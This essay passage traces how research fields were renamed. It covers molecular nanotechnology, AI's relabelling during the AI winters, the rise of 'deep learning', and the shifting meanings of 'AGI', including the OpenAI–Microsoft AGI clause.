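Drexler's group began adding "molecular" to "nanotechnology" long before the 2003 act. MIT gave Drexler a doctorate in "molecular nanotechnology" in 1991, and Foresight used the phrase for its conferences. The adjective was meant to distinguish machines that build with molecules from everything else at that scale, but people soon used the longer term broadly too. In *A Policy Framework for Developing a National Nanotechnology Program*, Smith (1998) applied "molecular nanotechnology" to a research field receiving more than $1 billion a year in investment, far more than anybody was spending on assemblers.

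"Molecular manufacturing", which Drexler used from the early 1990s, lasted better. It names a goal rather than a size, so chemists who made very small particles had no obvious claim to it. In 1991, Drexler and some Silicon Valley executives founded the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, which gave small research grants. The RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, used the phrase in the title of a 1995 report, and the House used it in its bill.

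Foresight expected to lose each name in turn. Peterson complained in 1998 that "wannabes looking for funding" picked up attractive terms, and predicted that "we'll probably have to keep migrating". In its newsletter the next year, Foresight encouraged members to try other terms on researchers, policymakers and the public, and to report how the conversations went.

By October 2003 Drexler was willing to give up the original word. In *From Nanotech to Zettatech*, Drexler (2003) told a working group of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, that the natural course was to let "nanotechnology" mean any technology with significant nanoscale features. One advantage was that computer chips would then count, which would make sweeping fears of nanotechnology look absurd. For his own goal he suggested "zettatechnology", from the prefix for a sextillion (1 followed by 21 zeros), roughly the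 number of designed parts in a product large enough to see and hold. Modzelewski used the word only to dismiss "the zettatechnology/molecular manufacturing/Foresight folks".

Pat Gratton, who wrote to Foresight's website, proposed the name "mechutechnology" in *Rename Feynman/Drexler Nanotech to Mechutech* and, like Drexler, would have left "nanotechnology" to everyone else. Gratton feared that people would otherwise expect Drexler's results from ordinary nanoscale research, and that funding would collapse when those results did not arrive. Gratton thought earlier replacements had failed because they were long, broad and inaccurate, and because the press had never adopted them. But journalists had no reason to learn "mechutechnology" either, and Foresight itself went on using other names.

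One later name was "atomically precise manufacturing", which Drexler used in his 2013 book *Radical Abundance*. It describes a measurable property and does not bring self-replicating robots to mind. The US Department of Energy held a workshop under that name in 2015 and later funded some research on it. But the older phrase, "molecular manufacturing", survived. In *Atomically precise manufacturing as the future of nanotechnology*, Foresight asked whether the idea was gaining credibility and discussed an article that was about "molecular manufacturing". Investment researchers at Contrary Research still used the phrase in *The Prospects of Molecular Manufacturing* (2023).

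### Why the new names won so little

The new names did help Drexler's idea get serious consideration. "Molecular manufacturing" was specific enough for the House to put a study of it in a bill, and the National Research Council later examined the idea on its merits. But a specific name also made the proposal easy to exclude. While it was simply called "nanotechnology", nobody could fund nanotechnology and openly leave it out. Once it had its own name, a lobbyist could ask Congress to delete one section and keep the rest of the bill.

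Drexler blamed the lack of money on the NNI, which he said in 2003 shut out work aimed explicitly at molecular nanotechnology. He also said that laboratories and start-ups with that aim had to hide it. Foresight Institute's *Parricide* accused scientists of appropriating the word, collecting the money that Drexler's promises had attracted, and then discouraging the research that might fulfil them. Tinker's account of the lobbying is better evidence than these accusations from the losing side, because it comes from the winners.

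The other explanation is technical doubt, which predated the NNI. Stix (1996), in *Waiting for Breakthroughs*, reported that researchers working at the nanometre scale were challenging the futurists' predictions. An interviewee in the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* was already raising the problem of fat and sticky fingers in 1997. The doubters therefore cannot have invented these objections to protect the NNI, though they may have pressed them harder once it existed.

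In a reply to Keiper, Jones, the physicist who doubted that nanotechnology had a single origin, said he thought Drexler had drawn the wrong lessons from biological machines. Physics in water at the nanometre scale is so unlike everyday mechanics that these machines work on different principles from factory machinery. Jones also pointed out that many researchers, no doubt some with NNI money, had used scanning tunnelling microscopes to carry out individual chemical reactions, though the work had proved harder and less useful than people expected. If those experiments count as steps towards molecular manufacturing, Keiper's claim that it received no federal funding is too strong.

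Jones estimated that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research took place in the United States, and he thought the American quarrel was irrelevant in China, Korea and Japan. If the quarrel alone explained the lack of large molecular manufacturing programmes, one of those countries might have started one. This test is imperfect because British and Japanese funders had been defining "nanotechnology" by size since 1987.

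Grodal and O'Mahony (2017), in *How Does a Grand Challenge Become Displaced?*, followed five communities from 1986 to 2005. They treated molecular manufacturing as the field's original "grand challenge", an ambitious goal with no clear route to it, and found that the strategies that won it wide support also helped to replace it with less ambitious goals. For example, a company that needs a product within a few years can support a grand vision and still spend its money on something it can finish sooner. This explanation doesn't require a plot against molecular manufacturing or a flaw in its physics. Hudson (2018), in *Field mobilization and how little we know… #PhD*, summarized the article as a story of big dreams cut down by the short-term needs of funders and boosters.

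Their account holds only if molecular manufacturing was originally a shared goal. Jones called the story of a takeover "hugely misleading". But The New Atlantis (2004) argued that politicians thought they were investing in molecular manufacturing, and the House's study shows that at least some of them took it seriously. But when Hall spoke of making materials "atom by atom", he could equally have meant what scientists were already doing with microscopes.

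Exclusion and doubt also reinforced each other, because sceptics wanted experiments before they would support funding, and Drexler's group needed funding to do the experiments. The lobbying of 2003 removed one chance to break that circle, and the agencies passed up another after 2006. Still, exclusion explains the wording of the act better than it explains what happened afterwards. *Parricide* conceded that hostility to the original goal had "faded somewhat", and the Department of Energy eventually paid for some of the work, but no government has followed with a programme close to the scale of the NNI.

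## How AI researchers worked under other names when "artificial intelligence" lost favour

Drexler's group lost control of the word "nanotechnology" to scientists and officials who were better placed to define it. The people who coined "artificial intelligence" kept control of their term, but it became associated with broken promises. Some researchers certainly kept their grants by calling their work something else. According to the usual history, researchers did this both times the term lost favour, in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s. But many of the other names were older than the stigma or described work that really was different.

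### A name chosen to avoid "cybernetics"

In 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician who had just arrived at Dartmouth College, joined Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon in proposing that ten men spend two months of a summer on a "study of artificial intelligence". They would start from the conjecture that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the study.

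The Oxford English Dictionary has no use of "artificial intelligence" earlier than John McCarthy's, according to Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"*. McCarthy vaguely felt he had heard the phrase before but could never trace it. "I had to call it something," he said in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007).

McCarthy could have used "automata", the word for abstract machines that follow fixed rules. He and Shannon had been collecting papers for a book called *Automata Studies*, and he had hoped the contributors would write about artificial intelligence. One or two did, but several wrote only about automata. McCarthy admitted he had no right to complain, because one of the automata papers, by Stephen Kleene, became famous.

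The other obvious choice was "cybernetics", the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, whose best-known figure was the mathematician Norbert Wiener. McCarthy wrote in his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a book edited by Brian Bloomfield, that he invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought cybernetics' concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he did not want either to accept Wiener as a guru or to have to argue with him. McCarthy was recalling this some three decades later, but his account fits the programs he and his colleagues went on to write, which manipulated symbols.

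Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, the Dartmouth participants whose work McCarthy considered the furthest ahead, preferred "complex information processing" to "artificial intelligence" and kept using their own term for years, according to AI Myths' *The term AI has a clear meaning*.

Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, calls "artificial intelligence" a brand. In *Conjoined Twins* (2023), a column for Communications of the ACM, he argues that researchers at a few elite institutions used it to tie their work to lofty goals and win support. Whether work was called AI often depended on who had done it. In 1968 a team at the Stanford Research Institute published A*, a method for finding the shortest route, which they needed for steering a robot. It became a standard part of AI. Edsger Dijkstra had already published a closely related method, but he had no connection with AI and people didn't class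 his work as AI. So even when the name was most fashionable, plenty of researchers did similar work under other names without trying to hide anything.

### The Lighthill report

By 1972 Britain's Science Research Council was receiving a growing number of applications for AI research, and its chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The council published his survey, with replies, in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

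Lighthill sorted the research by its purpose. Some of it was advanced automation, such as getting machines to read printed characters, and some used computers to model the brain and nervous system. He thought both had clear aims and had made "rather respectable progress", although they had often disappointed expectations. But he thought automation had more in common with ordinary engineering, and brain modelling with biology, than either had with the other. He saw them as connected only by work he called "Building Robots", meaning devices that mimic human abilities without doing a useful job. He found the progress there even more disappointing and the reasons for the work hard to identify.

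Lighthill was therefore attacking the term "artificial intelligence" as much as the research it covered. If the work connecting automation with brain models was not worth funding, the council could pay for automation as engineering and brain models as biology, and would not need a field called artificial intelligence.

Historians disagree about why the council wanted the report. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), Haigh writes that it was meant to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in the country. According to an overview published with the online text, the council wanted an unbiased view, though Edinburgh was also pressing for an American computer. These accounts could both be true if the council already had doubts about an expensive laboratory. According to Haigh, Jon Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) makes clear how AI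 researchers had exposed themselves to this sort of criticism. They had blurred categories to turn narrow achievements into vast promises, so a critic could accept the achievements but dispute that they supported the promises.

The overview describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and the council itself, which lasted for almost a decade. According to Wikipedia's *AI winter*, as it stood in 2014, research continued at Essex and Sussex as well as Edinburgh. The article's previous sentence is therefore too strong in claiming that the report led to the "complete dismantling" of AI research in England.

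The next big British effort began in September 1982 with a review meeting on "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems". The council accepted the meeting's findings, and the subject became part of the Alvey Programme, a £350 million government computing programme.

The name "intelligent knowledge-based systems" described the research accurately, although it may well have reassured officials who remembered 1973. During the 1970s AI researchers had shifted from searching for general methods of reasoning to finding ways to represent knowledge. Elaine Rich wrote in her 1983 textbook that one of the few hard results of the field's first 20 years was that "intelligence requires knowledge". American researchers also wrote about "knowledge-based systems", though they were not trying to recover from the Lighthill report. Anybody trying to disguise a connection with artificial intelligence would surely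 have dropped the word "intelligent". The British government also had a new reason to fund the research, because in 1981 Japan had set aside $850 million for its Fifth Generation project, which promised computers that could hold conversations and reason.

### Whether there was a first winter

Many histories date the first AI winter to 1974–1980 and attribute it to the Lighthill report and, in the United States, to cuts by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Haigh thinks these accounts confuse the fortunes of a few famous laboratories with those of the whole field.

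His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the special interest group on artificial intelligence within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. The group had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500, after growing about 23% a year during what should have been the worst of the AI winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, by which time one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

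Conferences also grew, from the ten pioneers who started the field at Dartmouth to nearly 1,000 people registered for the International Joint Conference on AI in 1977. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books through the 1970s, while "cybernetics" and "automata" declined sharply. He adds that AI was becoming established internationally and at a much wider range of universities, though he gives no count of countries.

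These figures measure interest rather than funding. Joining a society costs far less than running a laboratory, and an American society's membership is weak evidence about British grants. Haigh accepts that the best-known American laboratories suffered. Congress had told DARPA to fund only work with a direct military purpose, so the large contracts that DARPA used to award informally now came with conditions. The researchers who lost these contracts were also the most likely to write memoirs and give keynote speeches, which may be why later writers remember the decade as a bad one.

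Membership is a good measure, though, of how researchers regarded the name. Thousands of people joined a group with "artificial intelligence" in its title, and in 1979 the community founded an independent body called the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Researchers are unlikely to have done this if they were afraid of the phrase, and there is little sign of stigma outside Britain in the 1970s.

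### The rise and fall of expert systems

An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from interviews with specialists. Edward Feigenbaum and his students at Stanford built several, including Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), Haigh says that people in the 1980s often promoted "expert systems" as a less controversial alternative to "artificial intelligence". The new name implied a more modest goal, which was to match one kind of specialist at one kind of task.

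Companies found expert systems easier to buy. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used XCON, an expert system that began with 480 rules, to turn customers' orders into working computer configurations. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1985, investment in expert systems was around $1 billion a year, according to estimates in Senator (2026), *Implications for AI Research*.

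The name "expert systems" was soon diluted too. At a 1984 panel discussion, published in the AAAI's magazine as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Roger Schank of Yale recalled telling a friend that his company's educational software used ideas from AI research but had no AI in it. The friend replied, "Oh, sort of like expert systems, huh?"

Drew McDermott, also of Yale, opened the panel with a worst case that he thought unlikely. The big government projects would fail, the companies would lose interest and funders would turn against the whole field. "Everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else," he said. Some people were already calling this scenario an "AI Winter", by analogy with the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

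AI lost much of its favour within five years. In 1987 the market for Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run the programming language that most AI researchers used, collapsed after general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun had become cheaper and then faster. At the end of that year DARPA abandoned its main project to build a self-driving military vehicle. Companies with expert systems found that they had to hire new experts to maintain the rules, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining them.

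A different name would not have prevented these failures, because Lisp machines lost to better hardware and the rules in expert systems were expensive to maintain.

Haigh's counts from English-language books show that the narrower name, "expert systems", became as common as "artificial intelligence" in the late 1980s but then declined faster. By 2010 even "artificial intelligence" appeared less than a third as often as it had at its peak. Narrow promises are easier to sell than grand ones, but customers can also tell sooner when they haven't been kept.

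This decline was much broader than the one in the 1970s. Haigh reports in *Between the Booms* (2024) that combined attendance at AI conferences dropped sharply after 1986 and reached its low point around 1999. Grants became harder to get, which left fewer openings for doctoral students. But he found no evidence that universities stopped teaching AI or that established professors left the field in large numbers. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

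### Which researchers were hiding

Wikipedia's article gave the common account, in which researchers then deliberately used other names for their work, including "informatics", "machine learning", "knowledge-based systems", "business rules management", "cognitive systems", "intelligent agents" and "computational intelligence". It said that some of them may have considered their field fundamentally different from AI, but that the new names also helped them get funding by avoiding the stigma attached to AI.

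The source for this was a 2005 New York Times article by John Markoff. In the sentence Wikipedia quoted, Markoff wrote that "some computer scientists and software engineers" avoided the term at its low point for fear of looking like "wild-eyed dreamers". This is decent evidence that people avoided the name, but not that avoiding it brought in money.

Ted Senator, who reviewed the expert systems boom for the AAAI's 2026 conference, also describes proposals in AI winters that replace "AI" with "machine intelligence", "automated cognition", "decision support" or "optimization". He does not count them, and at least one of the terms, "machine intelligence", is weak evidence that researchers were hiding AI work, because they already used it before the council published Lighthill's survey. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) examines a 1972 meeting at Lake Como where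 ten researchers, including McCarthy and Michie, discussed the social implications of "machine intelligence research".

"Business logic" is the clearest case of relabelling. In the 1980s, people used "expert system" for almost any program that automated a complicated process with encoded rules. In the 1990s, software companies sold the same basic idea under the name "business logic", and database makers such as Oracle added rule processing as a feature. Customers probably didn't know or care that it had once been called artificial intelligence.

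Senator counted the words in paper titles at Innovative Applications of AI, a conference for systems already in use. "Expert" appeared in 21 of 73 titles (29%) from 1989 to 1991 and 10 of 51 (20%) from 1994 to 1996. "Knowledge" fell from 18% to 8% over the same periods. The yearly numbers vary widely, with "expert" in eight titles in 1991, one in 1992 and five in 1993, so the decline looks more like a gradual loss of interest than a sudden move away from a damaged word. All these papers were also still presented at a conference with "AI" in its name.

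#### New methods

Some researchers who worked under other names did use different methods. Older AI programs reasoned with hand-written logical rules. From the 1970s, Fred Jelinek's group at IBM tried to recognise speech with statistics instead. Their program guessed each next word from the words before it, using probabilities estimated from a huge collection of text. Jelinek joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. By 1984 it could reliably transcribe speech from a 5,000-word vocabulary, though a mainframe needed all night to process a sentence.

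IBM did not regard the speech research of Jelinek's group as AI, although DARPA had classed its own speech research of the 1970s as AI. In 1984 the name "AI" attracted a great deal of money, so the group cannot have been avoiding it because of the AI winter.

Other researchers adopted statistical methods but kept the name "artificial intelligence". Judea Pearl, at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed Bayesian networks, which represent beliefs as probabilities and update them when new evidence arrives. His 1988 book on them changed the field within a few years. When Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote a textbook that gave these methods a prominent place, they called it *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. It came out in 1995, during the supposed AI winter, and still became the standard text at universities around the world.

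#### Specialisation

Growing fields also divide for ordinary reasons. Researchers on databases, graphics and networking all formed their own communities within computer science, and nobody suggests they did so to escape a stigma. In AI, two general conferences dominated the 1980s. By the early 2010s, total attendance had fully recovered but was spread across about a dozen conferences, many of them on particular subjects such as robots or computer vision. The main conference on data mining, the search for patterns in large collections of data, began in 1995 under the AAAI's sponsorship and became independent in 1999. Its founders are very unlikely to have been hiding a link with AI, since the AAAI paid for the early meetings.

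Stigma may still have made specialists quicker to leave. American funders in the 1990s tended to favour specific applications, such as image understanding or planning, over general approaches to AI. A narrow project description was therefore both accurate and what funders wanted, and an outsider cannot tell which motive led a researcher to use one.

#### Machine learning

The term "machine learning", meaning the study of programs that improve with data or experience, came into use for several reasons. Haigh cites the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, who found that many researchers already identified with machine learning or pattern recognition in the 1950s and 1960s. They did much of their work in engineering schools, and Mendon-Plasek argues that pattern recognition was never just a branch of AI.

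Neural network researchers had also been pushed out of AI. The 1955 proposal included "neuron nets", early versions of today's neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strength of many simple connections. During the 1960s and 1970s, Newell, Simon and others defined AI around symbols and logic. Rich dismissed learning from random networks in two sentences of her textbook. The term "artificial intelligence" had been captured long before it was stigmatised, so researchers who still worked on neural networks would have needed another name even without the stigma.

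Haigh gives two reasons why neural network specialists later preferred the term "machine learning". The AI winter had stigmatised "artificial intelligence", and symbolic researchers dominated bodies like the AAAI, which made neural network specialists more comfortable elsewhere. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, then chair of the main European AI conference, invited machine learning researchers onto its programme committee and found that few were interested. They already had a larger conference of their own, so they had little to gain by accepting.

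### What the narrower names achieved

The new names did appear in large budgets. Alvey had a section for intelligent knowledge-based systems. The European Union's research programme that began in 2007 funded AI under several headings, one of which, "Cognitive Systems: Interaction and Robotics", had €193 million. But nobody tested whether the same proposals would have failed under the heading "artificial intelligence", and in both cases the funders had other reasons to spend.

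The evidence on credibility is mixed too. A narrow name let buyers judge a product by what it did. From 1996, banks used neural networks to read cheques, and by the end of the 1990s people could buy usable dictation software for a home computer. But a narrow name could also get a bad reputation. In 2007 The Economist quoted Alex Castro as saying that the term "voice recognition" put investors off because they associated it, like "artificial intelligence", with systems that had not worked as promised.

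Relabelling hurt the reputation of the field as a whole. Techniques that worked became known as speech recognition, fraud detection or web search, and only the failures were still called AI. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 about the "stupid myth" that AI had failed, when it was "around you every second of the day". The myth also arose because people had long tended to stop calling a task intelligent once a computer could do it, as they did with chess. But researchers made the myth harder to correct by describing their successes in other terms.

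### The return of "AI"

IBM was one of the first large companies to use the term "artificial intelligence" prominently again. In 2011 its Watson system beat human champions on the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and the company presented it as AI. That same year, Wooldridge struggled to interest machine learning researchers in an AI conference. IBM was advertising to the public, and evidently saw more value in the term than specialists did.

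Neural networks, which AI textbooks once left out, drew a rush of investment after one won an important image recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. Most investors still called the technology machine learning. Haigh wrote in 2024 that only "in the last few years" had people started using the older term, "artificial intelligence", to mean mainly neural networks and the systems that generate text and images.

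The order of events suggests that good results restored the name "artificial intelligence". Nobody had to persuade others that the stigma was unfair, because the researchers behind those results had mostly worked under other names, and companies then called the work AI. The recovery took roughly 25 years from the collapse of the Lisp machine market. Corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion in 2024, according to the Stanford AI Index figures that Senator cites.

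Once the label was valuable again, people applied it more loosely. AI Myths gives the example of a European Union white paper on regulation, which defined AI as "a collection of technologies that combine data, algorithms and computing power". Members of the Dutch group ALLAI pointed out that this definition covers every piece of software ever written.

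## "Deep learning" and "artificial general intelligence": new names for ambitions that had lost standing

Most of the names that researchers used in place of "artificial intelligence" during the AI winters described more modest goals. Two later names described goals that were at least as ambitious as the original. From about 2006, researchers who wanted to build learning machines out of neural networks called their work "deep learning". A smaller group wanted machines with the full range of human abilities, and from about 2002 they called their goal "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Both groups were trying to revive research that most of their colleagues had given up on, and both names became famous. "Deep learning" still means roughly what it meant in 2006, but people now use "AGI" for so many things that even some of the companies trying to build it have tired of the term.

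### How neural networks lost favour twice

In 1969 Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of an early kind of neural network. A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers yes if the total passes a threshold. It cannot be set to answer yes only when exactly one of two switches is on, because if each switch passes the threshold by itself, the two together pass it as well. An extra layer of units between the inputs and the output solves the problem, but researchers had no widely accepted way to train one. When Geoffrey Hinton began graduate work at Edinburgh in 1972, the idea of achieving AI with neural networks was in disrepute, according to *Neural Net Worth* in Communications of the ACM.

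Neural network research was still "practically a dead field" when Yann LeCun went looking for others who studied it and found Hinton, then at Carnegie Mellon. That description comes from an interview with LeCun quoted in *Chomsky and the origins of AI research*. The interviewer treats "AI research" and "neural networks" as synonyms, which hardly anybody in AI would have accepted at the time.

Researchers revived the approach in the 1980s with backpropagation, a method that works backwards from a network's error to adjust the connections in every layer. They often called it "connectionism" or "parallel distributed processing", the title of a two-volume work that David Rumelhart, James McClelland and colleagues published in 1986. These names also described a theory of the mind, in which many simple units work at once and store knowledge in the connections between them. Psychologists would have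 wanted a name for that theory anyway, so the new names were not necessarily an attempt to escape the stigma of 1969. Researchers also kept the older word "neural" in the name of a conference they started in 1987, Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), which became the main one for machine learning.

### The story about paper titles

By 2000 neural networks were out of favour again, and people often say that the word "neural" in a title hurt a paper's chances even at NIPS. The story goes back at least to *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, a 2003 paper by Simard, Steinkraus and Platt at Microsoft. They wrote that the conference's organisers had pointed out in 2000 that "neural networks" in a title was negatively correlated with acceptance. The correlation was positive for support vector machines, a rival method, and for Bayesian networks.

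Simard and colleagues gave no figures and cited no document. Paper Copilot's *NIPS 2000 Venue Overview* lists 152 accepted papers but no rejected ones, so it can't be used to calculate a correlation. The story may well be true, but no published data seem to support it.

Even a real correlation would not show that the words put reviewers off. The researchers with the freshest ideas may have moved to newer methods, which would have left weaker papers under the old heading. Yoshua Bengio, who ran a laboratory in Montreal, gives better evidence of hostility. He recalled on the website Deep Dojo that he had to twist his students' arms to get them to work on neural networks because they were afraid of rejection, and that rejections did happen "quite a bit for all the wrong reasons". But he describes a prejudice against the subject, so a different title would not have helped much, since reviewers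 would have found the neural network when they read the paper.

Good results did not settle the matter. Simard and colleagues tested their networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They made extra training images by bending the digits slightly, as an unsteady hand might. Their best network misread 0.4% of the test images, which they believed was a record. The best support vector machine in their comparison misread 0.6%, but it had been trained on digits with simpler distortions, such as rotation and skewing. Their network also misread 0.6% when trained on simple distortions, so a sceptic could credit the record to the extra images.

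They also reported the practical objection that training a neural network seemed to require "arcane black magic", an objection that only easier training could answer.

### How researchers came to say "deep"

In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) began funding a programme that Hinton directed and that LeCun and Bengio joined. According to Facebook AI's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio*, the money let them continue their research and build a community of students and collaborators. "This is really where the deep learning revolution started," LeCun said. The programme was called "Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception", so at least one funder had accepted the unfashionable word "neural" before anyone relaunched the field. The programme later became "Learning in Machines and Brains".

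In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way to train what they called "deep belief nets", where "deep" referred to the number of layers. Their method trained one layer at a time, with each layer learning patterns in the output of the one below, and then adjusted the whole network. "Deep learning" soon became the usual name for research on networks with many layers. Rina Dechter had already used the phrase in 1986 in connection with a search technique.

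LeCun has described the change as deliberate. According to a second-hand summary of his account, published by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, "neural nets" had a bad reputation by 2003, people also found the term "too restrictive", and the new name helped revive interest. Bengio spoke of "the new wave of deep learning that CIFAR has promoted", which suggests that the funder helped to spread the name. The change was more than relabelling, because "deep" referred to networks with many layers. Many researchers doubted that anyone could train such networks, and Hinton's paper offered a way to do it.

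### What happened in 2012

In October 2012 a network from Hinton's laboratory won the ImageNet contest, in which programs had five guesses to identify the main object in a photograph. It was right about 85% of the time, and the runner-up about 74%. *La revanche des neurones* (2018), a French social history of the revival of neural networks, opens with someone recalling Hinton's arrival at the contest as an earthquake ("le séisme").

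Researchers had been using the name "deep learning" for about six years by then without a comparable effect. The winning network also owed little to the layer-by-layer method of 2006. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained it on 1.2 million labelled images with backpropagation, a method from the 1980s, using two graphics processors. They presented it at NIPS in a paper with "Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" in its title.

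Speech recognition gives similar evidence. According to the MEXC summary, Hinton placed three of his students as interns in the late 2000s at companies with leading speech recognition systems. Engineers there could measure how many words a program got wrong, so they had little reason to care what it was called.

The name may have mattered more at the start. If it made students a little less afraid of the subject, it may have drawn in some of the people who produced the later results. But CIFAR was already supporting the group two years earlier, so it is hard to say how much the name helped recruitment.

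Hinton, LeCun and Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for making "deep neural networks" a critical part of computing. The old term, "neural networks", had regained its standing alongside the new one, "deep learning", as one would expect if the results had removed the stigma.

The relaunch also caused a quarrel over credit. Jürgen Schmidhuber, another neural network researcher, complained in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* that the three "CIFAR-funded collaborators" cited one another heavily and overlooked earlier inventors. Some of the earlier work was his own, so he has a stake in the dispute. Still, readers who date a field from its newest name are likely to miss work published under an older one.

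### Why Goertzel wanted a new name for an old goal

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the phrase "advanced artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security for a Foresight Institute conference. Hardly anybody adopted the phrase. Goertzel says in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he learned of the paper only after he had spread the term himself.

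Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial, presumably because it implied that other people's AI wasn't real. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but liked the alternatives less.

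One alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using. Goertzel and Pennachin rejected it because its opposite, "weak AI", would be a rude name for a program like Deep Blue, which had beaten the world chess champion. Philosophers also used "strong AI" for the claim that machines can have minds. "AGI" kept the link to a recognised field and recalled the "g factor", the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

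Most researchers kept the name "AI" for programs that did one kind of task, while Goertzel's group adopted "artificial general intelligence" for the goal that the 1955 Dartmouth proposal had set for the whole field. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes the people who adopted the new name as frustrated with the field's narrowing.

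During the AI winter of the 1990s, anybody who even mentioned building machines that could really think came across as a "nutcase", Goertzel told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. The term "artificial general intelligence" was not yet in use, so the ambition was stigmatised before it had that name. Having a separate name made people with that ambition easier to find, both for each other and for sceptics.

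AGI attracted money and prestige later. Legg co-founded the laboratory DeepMind in 2010, and OpenAI made AGI its mission in its 2018 charter. By then deep learning had produced results that made a general machine seem less absurd, and those results probably did more for AGI's standing than anything its early supporters wrote.

### How "AGI" lost its meaning

Goertzel had anticipated problems with the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), writing that no real intelligence could be completely general and that "intelligence" was itself poorly defined. Legg had helped collect more than 70 definitions of intelligence. As more people used the term AGI, they disagreed about what would count.

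| Who and when | What would count as AGI |
|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | A system that rivals or surpasses the human brain and can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people |
| Microsoft and OpenAI's agreement, 2023 | Systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit |
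| Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, 2023 | Systems that can do things nobody directly trained them to do, which language models already could |
| Joscha Bach, 2026 | A system that learns and reasons much better than people after reading far less |

Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks people have confused how capable a system is with how general it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, a system well above the human level, or want to know whether a machine is conscious.

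Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) a "vague signifier" and argue that its definitions mostly suit the finances of the companies that use it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, admitted he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of the term. The criticism about finances applies better to OpenAI's contract with Microsoft than to OpenAI's charter. OpenAI published the charter more than a year before the companies' 2019 investment deal, so it probably did not write the charter's definition of AGI to fit the deal.

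#### The $100 billion definition

Under the 2019 deal, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces what happened to this condition. In 2023, according to documents that The Information later described, the companies agreed that OpenAI would count as having reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, a total of about $100 billion.

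Here the term was captured without becoming vague. The sum of money was a far more precise test than anything in the charter, but it had almost nothing to do with what Goertzel and Legg had meant. It might have admitted a very good advertising system and excluded a general intelligence that its owners gave away free.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft was said to be worried about a premature declaration. In October, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. Revenue sharing between the companies would end once the panel confirmed AGI. The panel never had to rule, because in April OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

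#### From "AGI" to "superintelligence"

The heads of AI laboratories began to back away from the term "artificial general intelligence". In 2024 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it imprecise and said he preferred "powerful AI". In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was not a very useful term. A year later he called it "an irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), a machine-written blog post that lists a Guardian article among its sources.

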